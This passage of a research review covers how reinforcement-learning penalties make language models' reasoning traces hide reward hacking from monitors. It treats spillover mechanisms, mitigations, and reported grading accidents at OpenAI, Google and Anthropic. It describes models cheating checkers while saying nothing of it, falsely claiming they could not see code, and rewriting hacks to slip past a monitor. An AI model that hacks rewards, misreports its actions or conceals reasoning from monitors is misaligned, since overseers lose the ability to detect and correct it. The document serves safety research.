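Here $g_z = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z\mid q)$ is the direction that makes the trace $z$ more probable, and $g_y = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid q,z)$ is the direction that makes the answer $y$ more probable after that trace. Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that contain the penalty.

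The term $r_{\text{pen}}\,g_y$ makes penalised answers less probable, as intended. But the same parameters also generate the traces, so this step changes the log-probability of any trace $z'$ by an amount proportional to $r_{\text{pen}}\,g_{z'}^{\top} g_y$. If mentioning a cheat in the answer and mentioning it in the trace depend on the same parameters, suppressing the mention in the answer also suppresses it in the trace. This effect, called parametric spillover, can change the trace even if the change doesn't increase the reward. It resembles the way rewarding one rollout can make another more probable in Huang and colleagues' analysis.

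The term $r_{\text{pen}}\,g_z$ produces conditional spillover. This term exists because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a penalty on the answer also makes every token of the preceding trace less probable.

Suppose a model writes ten rollouts that all pass a task using the same cheat. Each gets a reward of 1, minus 0.5 if its answer mentions the cheat. Five traces mention the cheat, and four of those lead to answers that mention it too. Of the five traces that don't mention it, only one leads to an answer that does. The average reward is 0.75.

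| | Answer mentions the cheat (−0.25 each) | Answer doesn't (+0.25 each) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the cheat | 4 | 1 | −0.15 |
| Trace doesn't | 1 | 4 | +0.15 |

Training therefore favours silent traces, although the grader read only answers and all ten rollouts cheated.

More precise credit assignment wouldn't solve this. Unlike a useless phrase, a mention of the cheat makes a penalised answer more likely, which lowers the trace's expected reward. A method that could judge each token separately would therefore penalise that mention more accurately than GRPO does.

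Conditional spillover ends if the model learns to leave the cheat out of its answer whatever the trace contains. The two rows of the table will then have the same split, and the pressure on the trace will stop. How much candour the trace loses may depend on how soon the model learns this.

### The first experiments

The earlier research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (Marks, Drori and colleagues, 2025), describes training Qwen3-4B on text puzzles with REINFORCE, the basic method that GRPO derives from. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would activate a detector, and it lost reward each time its answer contained the word "detector". The word also became rarer in the traces, and disappeared from them in one run.

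In a second puzzle, the model had to find the size of the largest island of 1s in a grid and submit it to a script that checked the answer. The researchers had added a random number to the correct answer stored in the script, so an honest solution always failed. The model could pass only by cheating, either by reading the stored answer or by altering the script.

When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the answer, it almost vanished from the traces. The models still read the variable and passed as often as before, but they mostly called it the "answer", which a reader could still understand. Tomek Korbak, commenting on the note, pointed out that a model can respond to a single-word penalty by changing the final-layer weights that set the word's probability, making it less likely everywhere. This change wouldn't work for more complicated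 forms of obfuscation.

The researchers had anticipated this problem and also tried a penalty based on meaning. Each command the model ran came with a short explanation. A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, saw only the explanation, not the command or the trace, and the model lost reward if the explanation mentioned reading the script. The researchers then applied the same judge to the traces but did not train on the result.

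| | No penalty | Penalty, 10,000 rollouts | Penalty, 40,000 rollouts (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for mentioning the script in the trace | about 0.32 | about 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Tasks passed | 93.8% | 82.6% | 87% |

Early in training, the model mentioned in its reasoning traces that it had read the script. Later, it worked through the puzzle again without mentioning that it had read the script. In most rollouts, the model claimed in its explanation that it couldn't see the code, although its command in the same turn read the code.

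Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied with several caveats. The cheat needed little or no reasoning, and with only one task the model could learn heuristics specific to it. The model could earn the task reward only by cheating. The penalty was based on explanations with the commands removed, which Shah considered about as close to grading the reasoning as one can get without reading the trace. Shah also doubted that the results were alarming, because the lower pass rate could mean either that rewards which encourage obfuscation hurt performance or that the penalty had reduced the bad behaviour.

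A reduction in cheating can't explain most of the change. Honest solutions always failed, so the pass rate measures successful cheating. It fell by about 12% in relative terms, while the judge's score for the traces fell by about 60%. In the longer training run, they fell by about 7% and 84%. Marks also replied that the effect hadn't been hard to produce. Both word penalties were the first the team had tried, though the judge's prompt took a few attempts.

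Shah's objection to the penalty itself is harder to answer. A developer would normally penalise reading the stored answer, and a model could avoid that penalty by not cheating. Here the model was penalised only for talking about cheating, which was the only way to pass. The experiment therefore shows what can happen to a trace when a model is rewarded for cheating and penalised for admitting it, but it didn't measure how often ordinary penalties create that situation. They might do so fairly often if graders prefer confident reports to ones that admit to shortcuts.

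### Three settings and two mitigations

The later paper used larger models and more varied tasks, with ten runs for each condition.

In the terminal setting, Qwen3-8B again had to submit an answer to a checking script. The correct answer was random, so the only reliable way to pass was to read it from the script. One penalty applied to the word "verifier" in the output, and another used a judge.

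In the hint setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers the researchers had chosen at random. The prompt included a hint that revealed the correct answer, for example by saying that a professor had told it to the user. The penalty applied when the model's answer mentioned the hint.

In the polynomial setting, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. It lost reward if its answer contained the derivative in fully expanded form. The model could avoid writing that form at all by using the product rule, which gives the derivative of $(x-1)^2(x+2)^2$ as $2(x-1)(x+2)(2x+1)$ without first expanding it to $4x^3+6x^2-6x-4$. The prompt included examples of this method, but the model didn't use it before training.

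Drori and colleagues tested one mitigation for each mechanism. "Mind & face", which Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed, uses one model (the mind) to write the trace and another (the face) to write the answer. The penalty can then change how the face writes without directly changing the mind's weights. But the mind is still rewarded when its trace leads the face to write an acceptable answer, so conditional spillover remains.

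Reward targeting removes conditional spillover by dropping the term that applies the penalty to the trace:

$$\Delta\theta \propto r_{\text{task}}\,g_z + (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{pen}})\,g_y$$

In the ten-rollout example, every rollout earned the same task reward, so with reward targeting every trace would have an advantage of zero, and training would no longer favour the silent ones. But reward targeting does not prevent parametric spillover in a single model, which is why the researchers also combined the two methods.

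The table gives approximate results. The reward is the task reward plus the penalty. "Detected" is the share of traces that contained the penalised content, according to the test the researchers used on the output.

| Setting | Penalty alone | Penalty with both mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, word penalty | Reward 1.0, detected 0% | Reward 1.0, detected 85% |
| Terminal, judge penalty | Reward 0.45, detected 6% | Reward 0.53, detected 21% |
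| Polynomials | Reward 1.0, detected near 0% | Reward 1.0, detected 26% |
| Hints | High reward, few detected | Reward near 0, detected about as often as without a penalty |

The penalty reduced detection in every setting. In the terminal setting, combining the mitigations completely reversed this drop without lowering the reward. But with the judge, the detection rate was only 17% even when the model had trained without a penalty. The mitigations can reverse the drop in detection caused by an output penalty, but they aren't designed to make a trace more candid than it would be after training on the task reward alone.

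The polynomial result shows that a penalty on the answer can change how a model solves a problem. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't obfuscation. The penalised behaviour was writing out the expanded derivative, so leaving it out of the trace concealed nothing. Developers might sometimes welcome such a change, for instance if a penalty on careless answers led to more careful reasoning.

The hint setting does involve obfuscation, because the model could not have scored well without using the hint. The mitigations also lowered the reward most in this setting. Each lowered it when used alone, and together they brought it close to zero. The paper's abstract describes the mitigations as a Pareto improvement, meaning that they improve monitorability without reducing performance, but its results support this in only two of the three settings. The near-zero total could come from wrong answers,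 or from correct answers that lost their reward because they mentioned the hint.

Reward targeting might have a drawback, because the term it removes is part of the true gradient of the total reward. Without that term, training no longer encourages the model to use its trace to plan an answer that avoids the penalty. This is desirable if the plan is to hide a cheat, but if the penalty is for rude or confusing answers, it removes a useful way of improving them. Developers may therefore want to apply reward targeting to only some penalties.

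The main drawback of Mind & face is the extra computation. A developer has to keep two sets of weights in memory, and the face has to process the whole trace before it can start the answer. This at most doubles the computation, according to the research note's discussion. In one setting, with two models of equal size and no optimisation, runs took 30% longer. Because writing up a conclusion is easier than reaching it, the face could be a smaller model, which would reduce the overhead. Mind & face was also less reliable by itself. In the note's experiment with the phrase "ground truth", the phrase was more common in traces than under the ordinary penalty in only five of ten Mind & face runs. The researchers took this as a sign that conditional spillover was also occurring.

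In agents that work over several turns, spillover may have another source that neither mitigation addresses. An agent usually sees its earlier answers when it writes its next trace. If those answers no longer mention a cheat, the agent has less in its context to prompt it to mention the cheat in later traces. The complete recovery in the terminal setting suggests this effect was small there, but it could matter more in longer tasks.

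### Tasks the model never trained on

*Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* (Mitrani et al., 2026) reports that the effect can spread beyond the tasks where developers applied the penalty, which would make it more worrying. The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions containing leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's opinion. The system prompt told the model to ignore this information, but the reward favoured the answer that the information pointed to. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on three sets at a time, then tested each model on the remaining set and on medical questions where agreeing with a user's false belief could cause harm.

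In some runs, the model lost reward if the summary it wrote after its trace revealed the hacking, but the trace itself was not penalised. On the unseen tasks, the model still came to exploit the leaked information more often, and a monitor detected this in fewer of its traces. In one medical example, the model chose a user's mistaken treatment for a burn, and its trace misled the monitor about why.

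The published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs, so they don't give a typical rate. The leaked information also sat inside special tags during training, so the model might have learned to avoid discussing anything in those tags. To check, the researchers rewrote the test questions in ordinary prose. For models trained with a penalty on the trace, obfuscation still carried over to two of the four held-out sets, though less strongly.

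A bigger problem is that every run combined a flawed task reward with a penalty on either the trace or the summary. Some of the silence on unseen tasks may therefore have come from the reward alone, as in Yan and Hewitt's experiments. Training another copy on the same rewards without a penalty would show how much the penalty added to the silence.

These experiments answer Shah's objection about relying on a single task, but not the objection about easy cheats, because copying a leaked answer takes almost no reasoning. Drori and colleagues say their results are compatible with earlier findings that obfuscation doesn't seem to occur when a model needs the trace to complete the task. In such cases, the task reward opposes the pressure from the penalty.

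All the direct evidence of spillover described here comes from Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Korbak, commenting on the note, expected the effect to shrink with model size and with more training in reasoning. Another commenter suggested that size matters because a small model may barely distinguish its trace from its answer and treat both as parts of one response. OpenAI's researchers report in *Monitoring monitorability* that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability at frontier scale. This is encouraging, but an overall measure of reinforcement learning's effect could miss a loss of monitorability on the particular subjects that developers penalise in answers.

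The same commenter proposed telling the model in its system prompt that admissions in the answer might reduce its reward, but admissions in the trace would not. If larger models then kept their traces candid, the idea of a private space would be more plausible for them. The instruction might do less to prevent conditional spillover, because a candid trace could still make a penalised answer more likely.

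## What happens when the reasoning itself is graded

A penalty on outputs changes the trace only through spillover, but a penalty on written plans to cheat acts on the trace directly. A model can avoid the second kind of penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing the plan down. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites several studies, including OpenAI's from March 2025, as finding that training a model against a monitor can make its traces less informative. Newer experiments and a series of accidents at large developers show more clearly when such a penalty corrects behaviour, when it changes only the wording, and how much grading that takes.

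### Google's small run

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

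- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run.
- Features of solutions that tend to go with reward hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The three figures measure different things, so it helps to put them on one scale. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start.

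| | Start of the run | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the trace mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the trace doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, open hacking fell by about a tenth and silent hacking quadrupled, so the penalty did not correct the behaviour. But nearly two-thirds of the hacks still appeared in the trace at the end, so a monitor would have remained useful. The 61% fall in terminology overstates the drop in disclosure, because a word count also falls when a trace mentions a hack once instead of five times.

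Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader couldn't see the model's thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is good evidence that grading the thoughts caused the fall in mentions in the first. The comparison is weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in hacking, since a flawed task reward can produce such a rise without a penalty on the trace. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

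### Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward

The mentions in Google's comparison run held steady when only the output counted, but Yan and Hewitt's models went quiet under those conditions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measured how much a monitor's verdict adds to whatever the task reward does by itself. They built three environments with a loophole in each:

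- **Programming.** The model saw two tests, and the reward depended only on those. A third, hidden test showed whether it had written a general solution or had merely fitted the two.
- **Mathematics.** Any negative answer counted as correct. The questions were hard, and the system prompt hinted that negative answers earned more.
- **Formalisation.** The model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward checked only that the translation compiled, so an empty statement earned as much as a faithful one.

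Qwen models with 7 billion parameters were trained with GRPO. Some runs used only the task reward. Others added a bonus when a second model judged that the model being trained wasn't reward hacking. The second model read the prompt and the reasoning trace but not the answer.

Even when trained on the task reward alone, the mathematics and formalisation models learned to hack after writing traces that read like real attempts. Adding the monitor's bonus made the traces less informative in all three environments. The bonus slowed the growth of hacking but didn't prevent it.

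Anwar and colleagues repeated the formalisation experiment with Gemma-4-12B-IT. Each figure below averages three runs, at the beginning and end of training.

| Reward | Hacking rate | Monitor's accuracy | Faithful translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 5.6% → 83.2% | 73.5% → 17.1% | 16.5% → 10.4% |
| Task and monitor | 5.6% → 97.6% | 68.0% → 1.9% | 16.5% → 0.6% |

By the end, the monitor's accuracy was close to the share of rollouts that weren't hacks, which is what it would score by calling almost every trace honest. If both columns use the same definition of a hack, the monitor caught at most 20% of the hacks in the first condition and at most 2% in the second. The monitor had therefore lost most of its ability to catch hacks before anyone graded the trace, and grading removed most of what remained.

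Training against the monitor produced fuller traces that contained less information about the hack. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility was close to 4 in every condition. In mathematics, coverage was 2.1 with the task reward alone and 3.3 with the monitor's bonus; in programming, it was 0.8 and 1.7 respectively. A judge can't tell from the text alone whether the answer came from a complete-looking derivation, so these scores are a poor safeguard once anything in the reward favours traces that look good.

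### Why a penalty can seem to work

In the programming environment, the monitor's bonus reduced hacking for about the first 400 steps. Then the model learned to hack without alerting the monitor, and hacking returned. The growth rule introduced earlier, in which a habit's log-weight grows in proportion to its frequency times its mean advantage, predicts this decline and return.

Suppose half of a model's rollouts are honest attempts, which succeed 40% of the time. The other half are hacks, which always pass the tests but incur a penalty of 0.8 if the trace mentions the hack. At first, only 1% of all rollouts are hacks that the trace doesn't mention.

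| | Share of rollouts | Average reward | Growth term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 50% | 0.4 | +0.046 |
| Open hack | 49% | 0.2 | −0.053 |
| Silent hack | 1% | 1.0 | +0.007 |

Silent hacking gets the highest reward but is too rare at the start to grow quickly, so training first replaces open hacks with honest work. Once the open hacks are gone, the average reward is close to the reward for honest work. If silent hacks then make up 2% of rollouts, their growth term is +0.012 and that of honest work is −0.012. From then on, silent hacking displaces honest work. A developer who stopped the run before that point would conclude that the penalty had corrected the behaviour, which would be true of that version of the model.

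In this example, the correction could last if honest attempts always succeeded, because they would also earn a reward of 1 and silent hacks would have no advantage. The problem arises on tasks where cheating succeeds more often than honest attempts do.

Chance also affects the outcome, so one successful run gives little assurance about the next, even with the same monitor and settings. Anwar and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with a monitor from a different family, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose prompt they had tuned to this loophole. In two of three runs, hacking stayed low, the monitor remained accurate and the model answered more questions correctly than it did with the task reward alone. In the third, hacking spread to nearly every rollout and the monitor's accuracy collapsed. Perhaps the model in the first two runs did not produce silent hacks often enough for training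 to reinforce them.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that repeated attempts help a model evade a monitor. Anthropic took training transcripts containing hacks that its monitor reliably detected, and had the model rewrite them to be less detectable. With one attempt, none of the hacks fell below the monitor's threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% did. Reinforcement learning against a monitor is more like the second test, because the model gets the monitor's verdict on thousands of attempts, though not the reasons for it. Anthropic says that it doesn't train against this monitor, and therefore considers the second test unrealistically adversarial.

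### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Anwar and colleagues also tried an alternative reward, which they derive from a limit on what any monitor can achieve. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property a monitor looks for, such as whether the output is a hack. The uplift $\delta$ is how much more accurate the best possible monitor becomes when it reads the trace as well as the prompt. They prove that

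$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

where $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the mutual information, the amount the trace tells a reader about $Y$ beyond what the prompt already told. If it is 0.02 nats, for example, reading the trace can add at most 20 percentage points.

Measuring this quantity requires knowing which outputs are hacks. The information that the trace carries about the output as a whole doesn't, and the two are related by

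$$I(Y;Z\mid X) = I(O;Z\mid X) - I(O;Z\mid Y,X)$$

The subtracted term is information about the output that doesn't help detect hacks. A trace might determine a program's layout and variable names but contain nothing about whether the program cheats. Raising $I(O;Z\mid X)$ therefore doesn't guarantee better monitoring, but a trace with no information about the output can't help a monitor.

For each rollout $i$ in a GRPO group of $K$, the new reward depends on

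$$\hat I_i = \log \pi_\theta(o_i\mid z_i,x) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(o_i\mid z_k,x)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own trace. The second uses the output's average probability after all the traces in the group. Suppose $K$ is 16, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other 15. The average is about 0.14, so $\hat I_i$ is about 1.7. If the probability is 0.8 after every trace, $\hat I_i$ is zero, because it doesn't matter which trace the model wrote. Training divides the result by the length of the output, scales it and caps it.

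The monitor's bonus favours traces that look honest, and the information reward favours outputs that follow from their traces. A hack after an honest-looking trace scores well only on the first, whereas an honest solution can score well on both. When training used both, hacking faded over the run in the programming environment, never became established in mathematics, and fell but did not disappear in formalisation. A comparison reward, which required the correct labels and was given for traces that led the monitor to the right verdict, kept the monitor about equally accurate in programming and mathematics.

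Adding the information reward mostly kept Gemma from learning the loophole, but the model learned little about the task. At the end, 18.4% of rollouts were hacks, compared with 97.6% under the monitor's bonus alone. Only 15.2% were faithful translations, slightly below the share at the start of the other runs, and the remaining two-thirds passed neither check. The monitor's accuracy was 51.4%, and since fewer than a fifth of rollouts were hacks, many of its errors must have been false alarms.

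A model could raise this reward by copying its answer into its trace. Anwar and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-OSS-120B science questions with prompts that described the reward. With the ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained the answer at least twice. With a prompt explaining that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers, 55.1% did, and the information estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064. They conclude that exploitation was rare, because a judge found explicit attempts at it in about 1% of rollouts. That seems generous, given how much more often the model repeated its answer, but repetition adds little reward if other traces predict the same answer.

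A private code is a harder problem, because the information reward is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a trace that only the model can interpret still earns it. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained small models to solve equations while making a monitor expect them to fail, which is more hostile than any ordinary penalty. Without the information reward, the 3-billion-parameter model left out steps it needed, and its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. With the reward, one of five runs returned to clear working and three partly misled the monitor. In the fifth, the trace stayed informative to the model and became useless to the monitor, but the model failed the task.

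The 7-billion-parameter model could mislead the monitor without such a loss of accuracy. The smaller model's need to write out its working had given some protection, which largely disappeared in a model only about twice as large. The equations were simple, so the larger model may just have needed less working.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* applies an objective of this kind afterwards, as a separate stage of post-training, to restore candour that earlier training has removed.

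### When the two scores conflict

Penalties on the trace don't always make it less informative. DeepSeek's language reward graded the text of every trace, and nobody has blamed it for traces that fail to mention cheating. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to predict, before training starts, whether grading will be harmful. It splits the reward into an output reward, which depends only on the result, and a trace reward, which depends only on the reasoning text. The output reward favours whatever computation produces good results, and the trace reward favours certain words. Whether the grading is harmful depends on whether those words can describe that computation.

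| Relation between the rewards | Definition | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Text that scores well also leads to better results | Rewarding valid steps in a derivation | More monitorable |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the computation accurately | Rewarding traces in capital letters | No change |
| In conflict | Text that scores well can't describe the computation that the output reward requires | Penalising mentions of a hack that earns the output reward | Less monitorable |

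A model whose reasoning is rewarded for using capital letters can still write in that reasoning that it plans to hack the tests. If the reasoning is instead penalized for mentioning the hack, the model can avoid the penalty only by hacking without saying so, or by not hacking and giving up the output reward.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the scheme on two tasks. In one, the model inserted a backdoor, a hidden weakness, into code, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips and had to give the final state. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under aligned and orthogonal ones. In the coin task, one length penalty was a conflicting reward because it pushed the model toward abbreviations that a reader could not interpret with certainty.

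Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to language models' strong tendency to write out what they are doing. They think this tendency may also explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation even though the reward favoured it. A short run can end before training overcomes this tendency.

The categories are useful, but which one a penalty falls into also depends on the problem. A penalty on plans to cheat conflicts with the output reward only where cheating earns more reward than an honest attempt. On a problem the model can solve, its trace can avoid the penalty and still truthfully describe a successful solution. Within one training run, the same penalty could be harmless on easy problems and harmful on hard ones, and developers often want hard problems because the model no longer learns anything from easy ones.

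The scheme also assumes that the trace starts out transparent, and it focuses on reasoning that the model has to write down to do the task. Two findings described earlier fall outside it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that models trained to write shorter traces stopped disclosing the influence of a cue even when they had room to mention it, so a trace could have disclosed that influence and still satisfied both rewards. In the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, traces misled the monitor under the task reward alone, with no trace reward to conflict with it. Both findings involve behaviour that needs little written reasoning. If a model can carry out a hack without planning, a developer can't infer that the trace will mention the hack just because the rewards don't conflict.

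### The accident at OpenAI

Google examined a small run, and the experiments used small models and clear penalties. In 2026 OpenAI found milder cases at much larger scale when it scanned past training runs with a system it had built to detect graders that could read reasoning traces. These graders were language models that read transcripts and scored them for the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts.

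Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's report on the accident, which OpenAI had shared with the AI safety organisation before publication. OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably hadn't done substantial harm, and gave two main lines of evidence:

1. **The graders' scores.** Seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the rewards that the affected graders gave.
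2. **The models' traces.** OpenAI's monitorability score, from *Monitoring monitorability*, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the score unaffected. It didn't repeat the much larger training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern that news of the accident would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large effect, which would have been plausible beforehand, but leaves some concern about disclosures that are rare and important.

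The review describes a possible case in which the model's trace refers to misaligned goals, such as acquiring power, in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader gives those rollouts a lower score. The model learns to leave the goals out, and nothing else about its traces changes. A comparison of average grades would miss the effect because it concerns only one rollout in 1,000. The monitorability score would also miss it because it tests whether traces reveal other things. Even if the test problems sometimes prompted such a disclosure, losing it from one trace in 1,000 would change the average detection rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

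Redwood put the probability that something like this had happened at around 3%. It doubted that such a model could carry out harmful actions unnoticed, because the trace would probably still reveal them. The bigger problem would be that, if the model had misaligned goals, its developers would have missed their best chance to discover them. Later models trained on its outputs could then inherit both the goals and the tendency to leave them out of the trace.

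OpenAI's staff may have read enough traces to rule out the case in the example. They told Redwood they thought that case was unlikely but couldn't share their justification. Redwood says the published evidence looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes the best about what OpenAI left out, but wouldn't convince one who assumes the worst.

### A small share of a very large run

A grader that reads only 1.5% of rollouts and mostly ignores the trace may be harmless, depending on the size of the run. OpenAI treats that size as commercially sensitive, but Redwood guesses that the reinforcement learning might have involved ten trillion tokens. If a rollout averages 10,000 tokens, that would be a billion rollouts, and graders would have seen the traces of 15 million.

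In OpenAI's comparison of grades, a grader that could see the traces agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as those graders agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If slightly different prompts change 3% of verdicts, as Redwood thinks plausible, the comparison can't rule out that the trace changed 1% of verdicts. For three possible sizes of this effect, the table shows the number of rollouts in which the content of the trace would have decided the grade.

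| Effect of letting the grader see the trace | Equivalent number of rollouts |
|---|---|
| Reverses the grade in 1% of exposed rollouts | 150,000 |
| Lowers the grade only when the trace discloses a misaligned goal (0.1%) | 15,000 |
| Adds variation one ten-thousandth as large as the total variation in reward | 1,500 |

The last row relies on an assumption that Redwood makes for want of better evidence, that an effect 10,000 times weaker needs 10,000 times as many rollouts to do the same damage. In the second row, 15,000 is 1.5% of 0.1% of a billion. (The review multiplies the same two percentages and gets a figure ten times too high.)

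In the puzzle experiment by Marks, Drori and colleagues, a penalty on a small model's explanations greatly reduced mentions of cheating in its traces within 10,000 rollouts. The number of affected rollouts at OpenAI could be above or below 10,000, so a share of 1.5% isn't reassuring in itself, but it isn't proof of damage either.

The comparison may exaggerate the risk. In the puzzle experiment, a large share of rollouts contained the penalised behaviour, while in Redwood's example one exposed rollout in 1,000 does. Each update averages over a batch, and frontier runs probably use much larger batches, so a single penalised disclosure has less effect on the update. Frequent updates from unexposed rollouts might also restore disclosure if it helps the model elsewhere.

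Under GRPO, however, a small penalty from the grader for something in the trace could determine the whole update for a group whose grades are otherwise equal. DeepSeek's language reward could have the same effect.

To address the question of scale, OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the amounts of training tested weren't enough to change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident a trace sounds. If the released models had 15 million exposed rollouts, these experiments were enormous. It seems more likely that Redwood's guess about the run is too high or that the affected stage was only part of the run. Redwood found the results compelling for the properties tested, but objected that different properties may change at very different speeds. It asked for versions of the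 experiments that track rare disclosures of misaligned tendencies.

Redwood also suggested a better way to report the pressure. Developers could score the same rollouts with and without the trace, average the difference over several versions of the grader's prompt, and divide it by the standard deviation of the reward during training. The result would measure how much of the reward depended on the trace, without revealing the size of the run.

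### Anthropic's repeated accidents

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a larger exposure, with less evidence about its effects. A technical error had given reward code, and in some cases preference models, access to reasoning traces in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error was confined to three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood gives the 8% figure for all three models.

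Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long traces, compared with about 0% for earlier models. This comparison is a poor test of the error's effect because Claude Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor, had the same error, and Mythos Preview was also much more capable.

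In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is good evidence against a private code in mathematical traces, since a paraphrase would have destroyed it. But the test can't detect omissions, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out. Google's run and Redwood's example both suggest that omission is the change to expect.

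Anthropic's case for the model's safety relies little on candid reasoning traces. Its risk update states that a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect harmful attempts in general. It makes the narrower claim that if the trace doesn't legibly discuss a topic, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. Grading the trace weakens this claim less than it weakens candour, because learning not to mention a topic doesn't make a model better at complicated reasoning without text.

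Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier accidents at Anthropic. In one, an error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's samples to oversight, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning traces were also exposed to oversight during training, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

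Redwood argues that the larger error should have been easy to find. If someone had read the exact input to the reward function for 100 random episodes, the chance of missing an error that affects 8% of episodes would have been $0.92^{100}$, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have missed the smaller error 99% of the time. For such cases, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the trace of a finished rollout and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a few hours' work would have exposed the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a fairly reliable way to catch faulty environments before training on them.

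The post also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning traces out of the reward. OpenAI's scan later showed that some had been included. Neither the company nor its critics could have known this from the models' behaviour, and a developer's statement that it doesn't train on traces is weak evidence unless someone checks what its graders received.

Redwood doesn't think the accidents are the main reason for differences between companies' models. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the post, guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that training has in effect penalised writing down the rest. But Greenblatt thinks this is mostly because the models don't distinguish sharply between the trace and the answer, so pressure on one affects the other. The example traces used early in training are another likely cause. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos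 Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and that some models far back in that line had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer could therefore stop grading traces and still pass on the effects of earlier grading.

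## Whether developers can keep traces informative

Keeping graders away from the trace can't restore information that earlier training has removed, and it doesn't prevent the omissions that a flawed task reward causes by itself. Using separate models for the trace and the answer has the same limits, because it only reduces spillover from penalties. The developer view would hold for candour only if developers had a way to deliberately make traces more informative.

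### A reward for informative traces

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker, Louizos and Krueger make the information reward described earlier a separate stage of training. The earlier version worked alongside a task reward and a monitor's verdict. The new stage rewards a trace only for carrying information about the output that follows it, and nobody has to label which outputs are bad.

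The quantity behind the reward is conditional mutual information:

$$I(O;Z\mid X) = H(O\mid X) - H(O\mid X,Z)$$

The entropy $H(O\mid X)$ measures how uncertain a reader is about the output $O$ after seeing the prompt $X$. $H(O\mid X,Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the reader also sees the trace $Z$.

Suppose a model responds to a programming problem with a general solution half the time, and otherwise with a program that stores the answers to the visible tests. A reader who sees only the prompt has ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of uncertainty about which program the model will write. If the trace always makes clear which program is coming, the mutual information between the trace and the program is also 0.69 nats. If the trace points to the right program nine times out of ten, the mutual information is 0.37 nats, and if the model writes the same plan before both programs, it is zero.

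The algorithm still estimates this within each group of rollouts, but it now caps the reward at the group's 75th percentile. A trace that is already informative therefore gains nothing from becoming more so, and training concentrates on the least informative traces.

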